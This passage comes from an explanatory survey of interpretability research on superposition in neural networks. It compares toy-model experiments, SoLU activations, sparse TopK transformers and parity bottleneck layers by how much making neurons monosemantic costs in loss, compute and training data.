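Jermyn and colleagues first trained networks in the usual way, with biases starting near zero, and varied only the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. The loss was the same at every learning rate, but low rates left many polysemantic neurons, most of which fired for most of the features. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each and five had two. The remaining four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999 for monosemanticity.

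The monosemantic neurons had clearly negative biases and the polysemantic ones had positive biases, which suggested starting all the biases at about −1. But a neuron's typical input at the start of training is only about 0.125, so no neuron fires at first, and training stalls because a ReLU neuron that doesn't fire has zero gradient. The researchers therefore shrank the biases slightly at every step (a technique called weight decay) until neurons began to fire and learn normally. They switched the decay off for the second half of training, so the finished networks had settled into a minimum of the ordinary loss, without the decay penalty.

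Networks that started this way became highly monosemantic at every learning rate, with loss comparable to that of ordinary networks. The exact starting value mattered little as long as it was further below zero than the typical input was above it. Penalizing the neurons' total activation, a more standard method, produced about as many monosemantic neurons at its best setting but a slightly higher loss. A penalty that was too strong hurt performance, and one that was too weak left more polysemantic neurons.

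The authors weakly believe that the monosemantic and polysemantic solutions are separate minima. If a path of equal loss connected them, the neurons would probably keep changing after the loss levelled off, but they mostly didn't. In the absolute-value task, the more monosemantic networks had lower losses than the others. However, negative starting biases alone did not reliably produce monosemantic networks, and training also needed slower decay or a higher learning rate.

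### How the monosemantic networks work

The negative biases protect the neurons against interference, which we can roughly estimate. Two random directions in 64 dimensions typically overlap by 1/8. If about eight other features are active, each with an average squared value of 1/3, a simple readout of one feature has a typical error of √(8 × 1/3 × 1/64), or about 0.2. A reading of 0.1 is therefore weak evidence that the feature is active.

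In the trained networks, a monosemantic neuron gave no output for readings below about 0.4, twice the typical error. Above that point, its output rose towards the true value but stayed slightly below it, which is the best guess when some of the reading may be interference. When features were four times rarer, the threshold fell to about 0.3, and the same estimate puts the typical error at 0.1.

A single ReLU neuron can change the slope of the output only once. Some features had two monosemantic neurons, which allowed a second change in slope. The output was zero for weak readings, rose steeply for intermediate ones and then followed the true value closely, so the second neuron made the estimate more accurate for strong features.

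Even the most monosemantic networks kept a small group of very polysemantic neurons. Networks with input dimensions of 32, 64 and 128 had 33, 65 and 130 of them, respectively. Their positive biases keep them active almost all the time, so the ReLU rarely changes their values and the group computes a linear function. A linear function of 64 numbers has rank at most 64, so neurons beyond the 64th would add nothing. The authors could not explain why there was slightly more than one neuron per input dimension.

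This linear function is close to the best rank-64 approximation of the identity function. It adds 0.09 to 0.16 of each feature's value to the corresponding output. This is about as expected, since the diagonal entries of a rank-64 projection sum to 64, an average of 0.125 across 512 features. The small addition improves the estimate for weak readings, where the monosemantic neurons output zero even though the feature might be present.

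Each of these leftover neurons responds to nearly everything, but as a group they are easy to describe. The authors did not manage to explain the highly polysemantic networks, which solved the same task equally well.

### What extra neurons cost

The free result depends on width. When Jermyn and colleagues varied the number of neurons, the loss fell until there were as many neurons as features and then levelled off, while the number of monosemantic neurons kept growing. Comparing negative starting biases with ordinary ones gave three different results:

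- With 16 to 128 neurons, the losses were indistinguishable.
- With 256, 384 or 512 neurons, the more monosemantic networks did slightly worse.
- With more than 512 neurons, they did better.

The paper concludes that networks can be made monosemantic in this task without raising the loss, even when they have fewer neurons than features. But its own comparison supports this only for the narrowest networks, which had much higher losses than the wide ones regardless of how they were initialized.

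Extra neurons also take compute. Each neuron in the decoder has 64 incoming and 512 outgoing weights, so a network with 512 neurons has about 295,000 weights and one with 1,024 has about 590,000. The loss hardly improves beyond 512 neurons, so the additional compute mostly goes toward interpretability. One attempt to reduce the compute removed connections at random before training, but the loss rose so much that a fully connected layer did better for the same compute.

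The other condition is that few features are active at once. The networks began to turn polysemantic when about 16 features were active on average, a quarter of the number of input dimensions. With 128 active, almost no neurons were monosemantic.

Elhage and colleagues found the opposite trend, with neurons becoming more polysemantic as features became rarer. Their networks have too few neurons, and sharing them adds little to the loss when features are rare. The decoder has plenty of neurons, but the features must first pass through 64 numbers. If too many features are active, those numbers no longer determine which ones, and a dedicated neuron has no clean signal to detect.

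### Fewer neurons than features

*Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) provides the opposite case, the network with 50 neurons and 100 features described earlier. Each feature was present with probability 0.02 and had a value between −1 and 1. The network ignored half of the features under squared error but shared neurons between features under L⁴ loss, which uses the fourth power of the error.

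A short calculation shows why the exponent matters. Suppose a single feature is active with value 1, and the network outputs *a* for that feature and small errors for the other 99. The network has no biases, so its responses to the 100 possible single-feature inputs form a table whose rank is at most 50, the number of neurons. The argument behind the Welch–Rankin bound implies that the squared errors for each input add up to at least *a*² on average. If the errors are all the same size, each is at least about *a*/10.

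The total squared error of a sharing network is therefore at least (1 − *a*)² + *a*², which is never less than 1/2. A network that leaves out half of the features has an error of 0 for one half and 1 for the other, which also averages 1/2, so sharing gains nothing on such inputs. With the fourth power instead of the square, the sharing network's error becomes (1 − *a*)⁴ + *a*⁴/99, which is smallest when *a* is about 0.82.

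| Solution | Squared error per feature | Fourth-power error per feature |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore half of the features | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Share, with *a* = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.063 |
| Share, with *a* = 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.0056 |

Raising errors to the fourth power makes the many small ones negligible and leaves the penalty for a complete miss unchanged. The trained networks behaved much as calculated, with outputs at about 0.81 of the correct value.

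Their advantage was smaller than in the table, which assumes perfectly even errors and one active feature at a time. Ignoring half of the features gave 28 times the loss of the trained network. The best baseline without sharing also added a constant to the outputs of the ignored features, but its loss was still about 26 times that of the trained network.

The 26-fold ratio applies only to fourth-power loss, which penalises 50 complete failures far more than slight inaccuracy on every feature. It does not mean that a monosemantic network is 26 times less capable. By squared error, the best sharing solution in the table is about 40 per cent worse than ignoring half of the features.

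Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tried exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8, and all of them led to sharing, so the effect isn't specific to an exponent of four. They then moved one feature's activations onto the neurons that normally represent another. In every case they tried, the network output the second feature, which confirmed that the set of active neurons identifies the feature.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, found the same divide in 400 small networks. They calculated the least interference that any linear readout of a network's features could achieve and compared it with the theoretical minimum for that many features and dimensions. Networks trained on fourth-power error came within 0.02 per cent of the minimum, while those trained on squared error had 19 to 32 times the minimum, as one would expect if some features were barely represented.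 Random directions also come close to the minimum, so coming close is not an achievement in itself.

Elhage and colleagues showed with their absolute-value network that squared error doesn't always discourage sharing. Shi and colleagues note that this network ends in a ReLU, which removes some of the interference. The compressed-computation network has no final ReLU, so every error that leaks into a wrong output stays there.

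Language models are trained with neither of these losses. *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* (Gibson, 2026) describes a toy network that is closer to their case. The network had to spread probability evenly over a few given tokens from a vocabulary much larger than its residual stream, and its loss, like a language model's, measured the mismatch between probability distributions. Training gave each token its own combination of neurons, and the combinations overlapped. A loss based on probabilities can therefore favour sharing neurons between tokens, although Gibson warns that the result doesn't directly show what larger models do.

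### Changing the activation function

The amount of superposition in a toy network depends heavily on its activation function. In *The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models*, Lad and Kostolansky (2023) tested six functions in the storage model, with 200 features and 20 dimensions. With tanh, features hardly shared dimensions. With the sigmoid and with SoLU, the network packed nearly 20 features into each dimension when features were rare. SoLU was designed to discourage sharing, but here it was applied to the network's outputs instead of the layer that stored the features. The paper did not compare losses, so these results do not show whether reducing sharing raises the loss.

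In the blog post *Controlling Superposition*, the author gradually turned the ReLU into a linear function by raising the slope on its negative side from 0 to 1. With five features in two dimensions, the network went from representing five features to two, and the loss rose. With three dimensions, the loss hardly changed.

The author also trained networks to compress and restore images of handwritten digits, and the error was about the same at every slope. The author interprets this as a sign that superposition may not be necessary for good performance. But nobody knows which features those networks used, so the constant error might equally mean that the networks had about as much superposition at every slope, or that the task needed few features.

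### Where the free case ends

In these experiments, monosemanticity did not raise the loss when every useful feature could have its own neuron and few enough features were active at once for the layer to distinguish them. A network with fewer neurons than useful features has to share neurons between features or leave some features out. How much leaving features out raises the loss depends on how common and important they are, and on how heavily the loss function penalizes missing a feature completely.

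Nobody knows which side of this boundary language models fall on. In the toy models, researchers set the number of features, and the features were mostly independent. Nobody has counted the useful features of a language model, and features of text tend to occur together. Without a complete list of these features, researchers can't switch them on one at a time to compute the score *r*ᵢ.

Equal loss also would not prove that a monosemantic language model had learned as much as an ordinary one, because two models with the same average loss could differ in how much rare knowledge they hold. In one variant, Jermyn and colleagues made the rarest features appear about a thousandth as often as the most common. The number of monosemantic neurons kept rising long after the loss had visibly stopped falling, probably because the network was still learning rare features that hardly affected the average.

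## What did an activation function that discourages superposition cost?

Toy experiments can't show how much real language models gain from shared neurons. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic made the earliest direct measurement in large models in *Softmax Linear Units* (June 2022). They replaced the activation function in the MLP layers with SoLU, which weakens features spread over many neurons. With SoLU alone, models performed as if they were 30 to 50 per cent smaller. An extra normalisation step restored nearly all of the lost performance, probably in part by letting the suppressed features back in.

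### How SoLU weakens spread-out features

Transformers of the time often used an activation function called GELU, which multiplies each neuron's input *x* by roughly sigmoid(1.7*x*). This factor lies between 0 and 1 and depends on that neuron alone. SoLU uses a softmax instead:

SoLU(*x*)ᵢ = *x*ᵢ · exp(*x*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*x*ⱼ)

The softmax factors of all the neurons add up to 1, so a neuron with a large input leaves little for the others.

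In a layer of four neurons, the input (4, 0, 0, 0) gives the first neuron a factor of *e*⁴/(*e*⁴ + 3), or 0.95, so the output is (3.79, 0, 0, 0). The input (2, 2, 2, 2) has the same length, but every factor is 1/4 and the output is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). SoLU therefore leaves a feature of this size almost intact when it lies on a single neuron's axis, but removes three quarters of its strength when it is spread evenly over four neurons.

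SoLU also makes a shared neuron less reliable when its features occur together. Suppose features A and B each add 1 to the first neuron's input and the other three inputs are zero. Either feature alone produces an output of 0.48, but the two together produce 1.42, more than the 0.95 their separate outputs add up to. *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models* (Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the neuron overreacting, which makes it harder for the network to tell the two features apart.

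But SoLU also weakens monosemantic neurons that are active at the same time. It turns (4, 1, 4, 1) into about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02), roughly halving the two strong activations even if each neuron represents a single feature. If 16 neurons were equally strong, each would output at most a sixteenth of its input. Some of SoLU's performance loss may therefore be unrelated to superposition.

### The raw cost

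The figure of 30 to 50 per cent comes from preliminary experiments that Elhage and colleagues summarise in one sentence, where they add that the effect was greater in larger models. For a billion-parameter model, the formula given earlier implies a loss gap of roughly 0.05 to 0.09 nats. The paper's training curves show only the models with the extra normalisation. Because the paper doesn't report losses for SoLU alone or specify which model sizes correspond to 30 per cent and which to 50, readers can't extrapolate the trend.

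The benefit is just as uncertain. *Softmax Linear Units* reports an impression that SoLU alone made neurons much more interpretable, but its blinded test did not include SoLU-only models.

The figure could also be too low as an estimate of what superposition is worth, because SoLU discourages superposition without ruling it out, and a network with none might do worse. Or it could be too high, because SoLU makes activations very small, which can interfere with training. In a layer of 4,096 neurons whose inputs follow a standard normal distribution, for example, the root mean square output is about 0.0009 with SoLU, compared with 0.65 with GELU. Training can compensate by enlarging weights, but it may do so imperfectly.

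The typical SoLU output in this calculation is about 3.7 divided by the number of neurons, so it shrinks as layers get wider. This shrinkage would hurt larger models more even if superposition played no part. The largest models split each layer across several processors and so apply the softmax to separate blocks of neurons, which limits the shrinkage.

### The LayerNorm repair

To fix the performance loss, Elhage and colleagues added a LayerNorm after SoLU. LayerNorm subtracts the average activation from each neuron's activation, divides the results by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset to each neuron. The researchers originally hoped that it would correct the scale of the activations and make training easier.

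Multiplying all the activations by the same positive number doesn't change LayerNorm's output, because the standard deviation grows by the same factor. The denominator of the softmax is the same for every neuron on a given input, so it cancels:

LN(SoLU(*x*)) = LN(*x* · exp(*x*))

The denominator therefore doesn't affect what the repaired model computes. It changes only the activations before LayerNorm, which the researchers inspected. Since the denominator varies between inputs, it can still affect which text snippets appear to activate a neuron most strongly.

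LayerNorm can restore a suppressed feature. For example, one feature might produce the input (4, 0, 0, 0) and another the input (1, 1, 0, 0). The table omits LayerNorm's learned scales and offsets.

| Active features | Input | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| Second only | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
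| Both | (5, 1, 0, 0) | (4.85, 0.02, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.57, −0.58, −0.58) |

After SoLU, the second feature's vector is about one-seventh as long as the first's. LayerNorm then makes the two equally long, but it cannot recover the second feature when both are active, because it rescales all four neurons together.

Elhage and colleagues propose that SoLU creates two tiers of features. Features aligned with neurons dominate whenever they are present. Unaligned features have a large effect only when no aligned feature is active, because LayerNorm then amplifies what SoLU suppressed.

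### Performance and interpretability after the repair

"Softmax Linear Units" reports results for models with one to 64 layers, from about 10 million to 50 billion parameters, each roughly four times as large as the last. With LayerNorm, every SoLU model performed like an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size, and the largest matched one 1.01 times its size. SoLU seemed to do slightly better in larger models, but the authors thought the differences were more likely than not to be noise. They did not tune the training settings for SoLU, so it might do somewhat better with tuned settings. The extra computation slowed training by less than one per cent.

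The blinded interpretability test described earlier covered 60 neurons from the ordinary model and 60 from the SoLU model at each of five sizes. With SoLU, the share of neurons that passed rose from about 35 to about 60 per cent in the models with up to 40 layers, but only from 33 to 42 per cent in the 64-layer model.

With samples this small, the difference between two models has a standard error of about nine percentage points, so the gain in the largest model could easily be chance. The gains of about 25 points at each of four smaller sizes are too large to be chance. The authors don't know why the benefit shrank. Neurons in larger models may represent concepts too sophisticated for evaluators to recognise in two minutes, or SoLU may work less well in very deep networks.

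The authors also tested a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU. Its score was about halfway between those of the ordinary and SoLU models, so LayerNorm alone may account for some of the improvement. A single sample of 60 neurons is too small to say how much. Of the four combinations of activation function and LayerNorm, the paper gives both loss and interpretability for only two:

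| Model | Performance | Neurons that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Reference | About 35%; 33% in the largest model |
| Ordinary with extra LayerNorm | Not reported | About halfway, at 16 layers only |
| SoLU | Like a model 30–50% smaller | Not tested |
| SoLU with extra LayerNorm | Like a model 0.95–1.05 times its size | About 60%; 42% in the largest model |

The SoLU models helped the researchers find features they had missed. In a one-layer model, they found a neuron that fires on base64, a way of encoding data as text. The neuron also makes the model more likely to output more base64, which supports interpreting it as a base64 neuron. Larger models had separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and one for numbers that count people. The biggest improvement was in the early layers, where the researchers had previously made almost no progress.

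These findings don't show that each neuron had only one meaning. SoLU enlarges strong activations relative to weak ones, so a test based on the strongest activations, which the authors themselves came to doubt, is especially likely to give misleading results.

### Evidence of hidden features

If LayerNorm restores suppressed features, a neuron's weaker activations should look less consistent after LayerNorm than before. Elhage and colleagues compared text examples across the whole range of activation and had the strong impression that this was true. One author then examined a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially when they describe parts of the body, and sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fit this description. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after LayerNorm.

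This is what the theory predicts, but the check covered one neuron, and the author knew which examples came from before LayerNorm and which from after. The check showed that unrelated activations exist but didn't measure how much the model's performance depends on them.

Neel Nanda proposed several further tests in *200 COP in MI Exploring Polysemanticity and Superposition*, a 2023 list of open research problems. One was to look for neurons with low activation before LayerNorm but a large effect on the output. Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues tried these tests on a one-layer SoLU model in *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing* (2023). They removed weak activations after LayerNorm and measured how much the loss changed, but found no distinct group of weak activations with large effects.

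They then looked for positions in the text where the layer as a whole mattered but no neuron stood out. LayerNorm did not amplify activations there more than elsewhere. This is only weak evidence against hidden features, because if a feature is spread thinly over many neurons, removing one of its activations may change little. The team also did the work quickly at a hackathon, did not check the results carefully and considered the question unresolved.

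Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, found possible signs of a cost that tests of complete models would not easily reveal. They joined the early layers of one language model to the later layers of another and trained only a linear connection between them. The models had three or four layers and at most 13 million parameters. Feeding a SoLU model's activations into a GELU model gave a higher loss than the reverse, at every layer they tried. Brown and colleagues conjecture that SoLU reduces the capacity of the hidden layers, so that their activations carry less useful information.

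Another possible explanation is that the later layers of GELU models are harder to connect to, regardless of which model supplies the activations. That would also explain why the SoLU model again had the lower loss when Brown and colleagues joined each model to itself.

### Did performance return because superposition returned?

Elhage and colleagues point out that performance recovered once the model could use superposition again. They call this the first real, though circumstantial, evidence that superposition explains polysemantic neurons. But LayerNorm changed several things at once, and any of them could have contributed to the recovery.

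The extra LayerNorm may simply have made the models easier to train. *NormFormer* (Shleifer, Weston and Ott, 2021) added a LayerNorm at the same point in ordinary GELU models, along with other changes. Removing it from a model with 125 million parameters raised perplexity, the exponential of the loss, from 15.88 to 16.14. The loss therefore rose by 0.016 nats, and by the formula used earlier, offsetting that would take a model about 7 per cent larger. Shleifer and colleagues attribute the overall gains to making gradients, the signals that training uses to adjust weights, more even across layers.

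This suggests that the comparison in the SoLU paper favoured SoLU, since the ordinary models lacked the extra LayerNorm. With it, they might have gained more than the 0.01 nats that separated most of the pairs. But a gain of 7 per cent is far too small to account for all the performance that LayerNorm restored to the SoLU models, since a model that performs like one 30 to 50 per cent smaller needs a 43 to 100 per cent increase in effective size to catch up. LayerNorm may make a much bigger difference to the training of a SoLU model, however, because GELU does not shrink activations as SoLU does.

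LayerNorm could also have reduced the competition between monosemantic neurons. If 16 equally strong neurons are active instead of one, SoLU alone cuts each neuron's output to about a sixteenth. In a wide layer with LayerNorm, the output falls only to about a quarter, because the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of active neurons. The reduced competition would improve performance even if no neuron had a second meaning. LayerNorm may also do useful computation of its own, and *Re-Examining LayerNorm* points to evidence of this in small transformers.

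The repair did not always work in image classifiers. Hollard and colleagues added SoLU followed by LayerNorm to several small networks, at the point where each block's output joins the residual stream. Accuracy fell by nearly 50 per cent in networks with blocks from MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3, two designs for mobile devices, but by about 1 per cent with blocks from ConvNeXt, a more recent design. With MobileNeXt blocks, accuracy fell by 42 per cent when the normalisation elsewhere in the block was batch normalisation, which rescales activations using statistics from a whole batch of images, but by only 4 per cent when it was LayerNorm.

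Hollard and colleagues conclude that the designs with large losses depended on interference, but their measurements complicate this conclusion. In MobileNetV3, features overlapped little without SoLU and more with it, so the drop in accuracy did not come with less overlap. The costs in the two experiments are not directly comparable, because Hollard and colleagues applied SoLU to what each block writes to the residual stream, whereas Elhage and colleagues applied it to the neurons inside MLP layers.

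Replacing the extra LayerNorm with a learned scale for each neuron that stays the same across inputs would be one way to separate the explanations. This would enlarge SoLU's tiny activations but could not selectively amplify inputs with only spread-out features. If the change recovered most of the lost performance, the scale of the activations would explain most of the drop from using SoLU alone. If it did not, LayerNorm might still have helped by keeping activations steady during training.

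Researchers could rule that out by training with LayerNorm and fixing the scale only afterwards. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports a similar procedure for the ordinary LayerNorms of GPT-2. Removing them from models with up to 1.5 billion parameters took a few hundred steps of further training and raised the loss by less than 0.1 nats. An increase that large could hide the effect in question, so the experiment would also need to test a GELU model with the same extra LayerNorm. If the SoLU model's loss rose much more than the GELU model's, the SoLU model must have depended on rescaling each input separately.

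Even then, the model might have needed the rescaling for monosemantic neurons that are active together. A more direct test would be to zero the activations, after LayerNorm, of neurons whose main meaning is known wherever that meaning is absent. The resulting rise in loss would show how much the model relies on their other meanings. The left/right experiment already sorted examples as this test requires, but did not measure the loss.

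### Is interpretability ever free?

The paper prompted an early debate about whether to expect interpretability without a loss of performance. Sceptics argued that if a network benefits from representing more concepts than it has neurons, limiting each neuron to one meaning must reduce performance when size and architecture are fixed. They also argued that adding neurons would not solve the problem, because a network can always divide concepts more finely and perform slightly better each time.

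That argument is a reason to expect some cost, but not to expect a large one, since the gains from ever finer concepts may be tiny. It also depends on the assumption that ordinary training already makes the best use of the neurons. That isn't always true, since some of Jermyn and colleagues' absolute-value networks became more monosemantic and reached a lower loss at the same time.

Another concern was that researchers who accept only methods that preserve performance may choose ones that hide the complicated parts of a model. SoLU with LayerNorm is a plausible example. Elhage and colleagues warned that someone who looked only at the activations before LayerNorm could wrongly believe they had understood all the features. They still considered SoLU an improvement because they understood many more features than before, even if the remaining ones had become harder to study.

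*Understanding AI from the Inside* presents the SoLU result as a reason for later designs to constrain the whole network, for example by making its weights sparse, because a constraint on one part may leave the incentive to compress information intact.

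## Can a wider network with few active neurons win the loss back?

If superposition lets a narrow layer imitate a wider one in which few neurons fire at a time, researchers could train the wider layer itself and get monosemantic neurons by adding parameters rather than accepting a higher loss. Korznikov and colleagues tested this in small language models, and a sparse model with eight times as many MLP neurons reached the same loss as an ordinary one. Other designs apply the same idea with less memory or computation, but they usually need more of something else, such as training data.

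### The Sparse Transformer

The Sparse Transformer has five layers and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. Each MLP layer computes

*V*₂ TopK(ReLU(*V*₁*x*))

where *V*₁ holds the weights into the neurons and *V*₂ the weights out of them. TopK applies to each token separately, and a feature that it sets to zero can't return as it could in the SoLU models, because a later normalisation step has nothing left to amplify.

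Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. They combined seven widths with five levels of activation sparsity. The width M, which is the number of neurons in a layer divided by 256, ranged from 1 to 64 in powers of two. The limit on active neurons, K, was 8, 16, 32, 64 or unlimited, with unlimited K giving an ordinary dense model. Every model was trained on the same 4.9 billion tokens in the same order.

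### The exchange rate between width and sparsity

Wider layers and more active neurons both lowered the loss. The researchers summarised the whole grid with the formula

L = 1.696 · M^−0.038 · K^−0.015

If K falls by a factor of 8, from 64 to 8, the width must grow by a factor of 8^(0.015/0.038), or about 2.3, to keep the loss constant.

This rate applies between sparse models, and replacing a dense model with a sparse one requires a larger increase in width. For the rest of their study, the researchers chose the model with M = 32 and K = 8, which has a loss of 1.466. The dense model with the same loss has M = 4, so the sparse model needs 8,192 neurons per layer, eight times the dense model's 1,024. The formula roughly agrees, giving a factor of about five if half of the dense model's neurons fire on a typical token and about seven if all of them do.

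The formula also allows a rough comparison at equal width. If the exponent for width holds for dense models, a dense model with M = 32 would have a loss of about 1.35. Limiting a layer of that width to eight active neurons would therefore raise the loss by roughly 0.11 nats. The extra width makes up for this increase only in comparison with a narrower model.

These estimates are rough. For the chosen model, the formula predicts a loss of 1.441, which is 0.025 nats too low. An error of that size corresponds to a factor of about 1.6 in width, so the figure of 2.3 could easily be off by half. Unlike the Chinchilla formula, this one also has no floor, so it can't be right far outside the range of the experiments, where it would predict a loss of zero for a wide enough network.

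Making the MLP layers eight times wider increases the parameter count somewhat less than eightfold, because the attention layers stay the same size. Excluding token embeddings and assuming standard attention, the sparse model has about 22 million parameters and the dense one about 4 million. The sparse layer uses only eight columns of *V*₂ for each token, but it has to calculate all 8,192 activations to find the eight largest. Even if the software skipped every zero, the sparse model's MLP layers would need four times as many multiplications as the dense model's.

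### What the extra neurons bought

The sparse model's neurons were much easier to explain than those of the dense model with the same loss, scoring 0.866 against 0.605. Width alone helped little, raising the dense models' score only from 0.565 at M = 1 to 0.667 at M = 32, so most of the improvement came from limiting the number of active neurons.

Korznikov and colleagues also inspected 20 randomly chosen neurons and found a specific concept for each. One neuron fires on the word "lesson" when a story ends with a moral, and another fires on loud noises. The weaker activations are less specific. For example, one neuron fires most strongly on the colon or dash just before a surprise, as in "something they had never seen before: a dead bird". It also fires, at a tenth of its peak, on the word "it" in a sentence about a girl who dislikes a flickering light. TopK removes most weak activations,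 but those in the top eight could still carry a second meaning.

The model's predictions often depend on few neurons. Given the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the full model predicts "eat" with a probability of 98 per cent. It keeps about 95 per cent of that probability when all but 11 MLP neurons are set to zero. The researchers searched for small sets of neurons like this on 16 prompts. On 15 of them, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to keep 95 per cent of the original probability, and the median was 12.

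But a small circuit may not be the whole explanation. Three neurons were enough to predict "mirror" after "She brushed her hair and looked in the", but switching off those three left 90 per cent of the probability intact, so other neurons must have supported the same prediction. The researchers don't report searching a dense model for similarly small circuits, so we can't tell from the small circuits alone how much the sparsity helped.

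### Compressing the sparse layer again

If dense layers are compressed versions of wide sparse ones, compressing the Sparse Transformer should make its neurons polysemantic. To test this, Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to produce the same outputs from the same inputs as the Sparse Transformer's middle MLP layer, which has 8,192 neurons. The copy was fairly accurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.078.

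They then measured how active each dense neuron was, on average, when a given sparse neuron fired. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80 per cent of this activity. In the other direction, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80 per cent of the links to each dense neuron. One dense neuron had its strongest links to four sparse neurons with unrelated functions. These fired on "own" (helping to predict body parts), "they" (verbs), "together" ("again" or "in") and "upon" (expressions of time).

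The figure of 150 adds little to the figure of 20. If each of 8,192 neurons is linked to about 20 of 1,024, each of the 1,024 must be linked to about 160 of the 8,192 on average. The links are also statistical, and some may exist only because two features often occur together, so the count doesn't show that the dense neuron has 150 separate meanings.

The weights give more direct evidence of mixing. For each dense neuron, the researchers averaged the weight vectors of the sparse neurons linked to it, weighted by link strength, and compared the result with the dense neuron's own weights. The cosine similarity was typically about 0.60, compared with 0.15 after shuffling. Dense neurons therefore resemble blends of the sparse neurons, though the match is far from perfect.

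Sparse neurons that often fired together overlapped more in the dense layer than those that rarely did. This result fits the storage argument less well, because sharing does the least harm between features that rarely occur together, so one would expect the dense layer to separate those that often do. Perhaps neurons that fire together have similar effects on the output, in which case merging them does little harm.

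The experiment shows that compression can produce polysemantic neurons from features learned on real text, but not that a dense language model trained from scratch contains a hidden version of the same sparse network. The dense layer learned only to copy outputs, and the researchers don't report the language-modelling loss of a model that uses it.

### Overlap in the residual stream

Features in the wider, sparse network don't have to share neurons, but they still have to share the residual stream. Each layer's 8,192 neurons write into only 256 dimensions, so by the Welch–Rankin bound, at least two of their output directions must overlap by 0.06 or more. If overlaps of this size were typical and had random signs, the other seven active neurons in a layer would interfere with one neuron's signal by about 0.16 of its size. With 40 active neurons across all five layers, the interference would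 be about 0.39.

A test of sparse autoencoders on the same model suggests that the outputs are hard to separate. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer's outputs, each of which is exactly a sum of eight known vectors. They gave it as many features as the layer has neurons and allowed eight to be active at once, so a perfect solution existed. The average cosine similarity between each true output vector and the most similar learned one was 0.465, compared with about 0.23 for the best match among 8,192 random vectors. A transcoder, which also received the layer's inputs, reached 0.709. The autoencoder's poor result could come from its training method as well as from overlap in the stream.

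Dense models also have more neurons than residual dimensions, so they have this overlap too. Nobody has measured whether it grew when the neurons became monosemantic. If it did, some of the superposition has moved from the neurons to the residual stream, where a list of neuron meanings would not reveal it. Removing it there would require a much wider stream, which would make every part of the network larger.

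The experiments were also limited in scale. A five-layer model trained on children's stories needs few rare facts, the features that should gain most from sharing neurons. The researchers trained each of the 35 models only once, with the same random seed, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs. Very wide layers also wasted neurons. At K = 8, 3.5 per cent of neurons were dead (almost never active) at M = 32 and 22.9 per cent at M = 64, even though the researchers restarted inactive neurons throughout training. Doubling the width therefore increased the number of working neurons by only about 60 per cent.

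### Directions that need no storage

A model can also have a separate sparse layer that its MLP layers must read from. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) placed a sparse layer before every MLP layer. The sparse layer replaces the MLP layer's input with a sum of a few directions from a long fixed list, and each direction serves as a candidate feature.

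Storing and searching a long list in every layer would take a lot of memory and computation, so their parity transformer calculates the directions as needed. It writes a feature's number in binary. For each coordinate of the direction, it counts the ones among a fixed selection of the binary digits and assigns a positive sign if the count is even and a negative sign if it is odd. For example, feature 6 is 110 in binary, so a coordinate that depends on the first two digits gets a positive sign because both are ones.

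In a stream of *d* dimensions, this method can produce about *d*² directions, no two of which overlap by more than 2/√*d* + 1/*d*. If *d* is 1,024, that is about a million directions with a maximum overlap of about 0.06. To avoid scoring every feature, the model first scores a small group, keeps the best matches and then, in one or two further steps, considers only the features linked to them.

The table gives training speed on identical hardware in thousands of tokens per second. In the last two columns, the sparse layer stores its directions and scores all of them.

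| Model | Dense | Parity | Stored directions | Parameters with stored directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 205 million parameters, two levels | 1,410 | 958 | 305 | 1.0 billion |
| 205 million parameters, three levels | 1,410 | 684 | 86 | 3.4 billion |
| 1.3 billion parameters, two levels | 255 | 209 | 81 | 4.5 billion |

The parity transformer runs more slowly than a dense model, but its larger disadvantage is that it learns much less from each token. The 1.3-billion-parameter version reached a loss of 2.808 after 20 billion tokens, while a dense model of the same size reached 2.828 after 3 billion. The parity transformer therefore needed 6.7 times as much data and ran 1.22 times slower, so training took about eight times as long. The same calculation gives about 14 times for the two-level model with 205 million parameters. Mack and colleagues estimate 8 to 14 times for the larger size.

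Comparing the models at matched loss doesn't show how much better the dense model would be with the same data. In the Chinchilla formula, the part of the loss that depends on the number of training tokens D is 410.7/D^0.28, which falls by nearly 0.4 nats between 3 and 20 billion tokens. This is only a rough estimate because the constants were fitted to other data, but it suggests a large gap at equal data. It also shows that the dense model stopped training while its loss was still falling quickly, so the cost ratio might be different after longer training.

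The design makes superposition explicit, because researchers know each direction and can see which are active, but the directions still overlap. The MLP neurons behind the sparse layer are ordinary and can still be polysemantic. The residual stream also carries information past the sparse layer to the attention layers. Editing a few of the sparse layer's features changed the model's answers more reliably than editing sparse autoencoder features did, but the sparse layer's features did worse on automated explanation tests.

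### Codebooks

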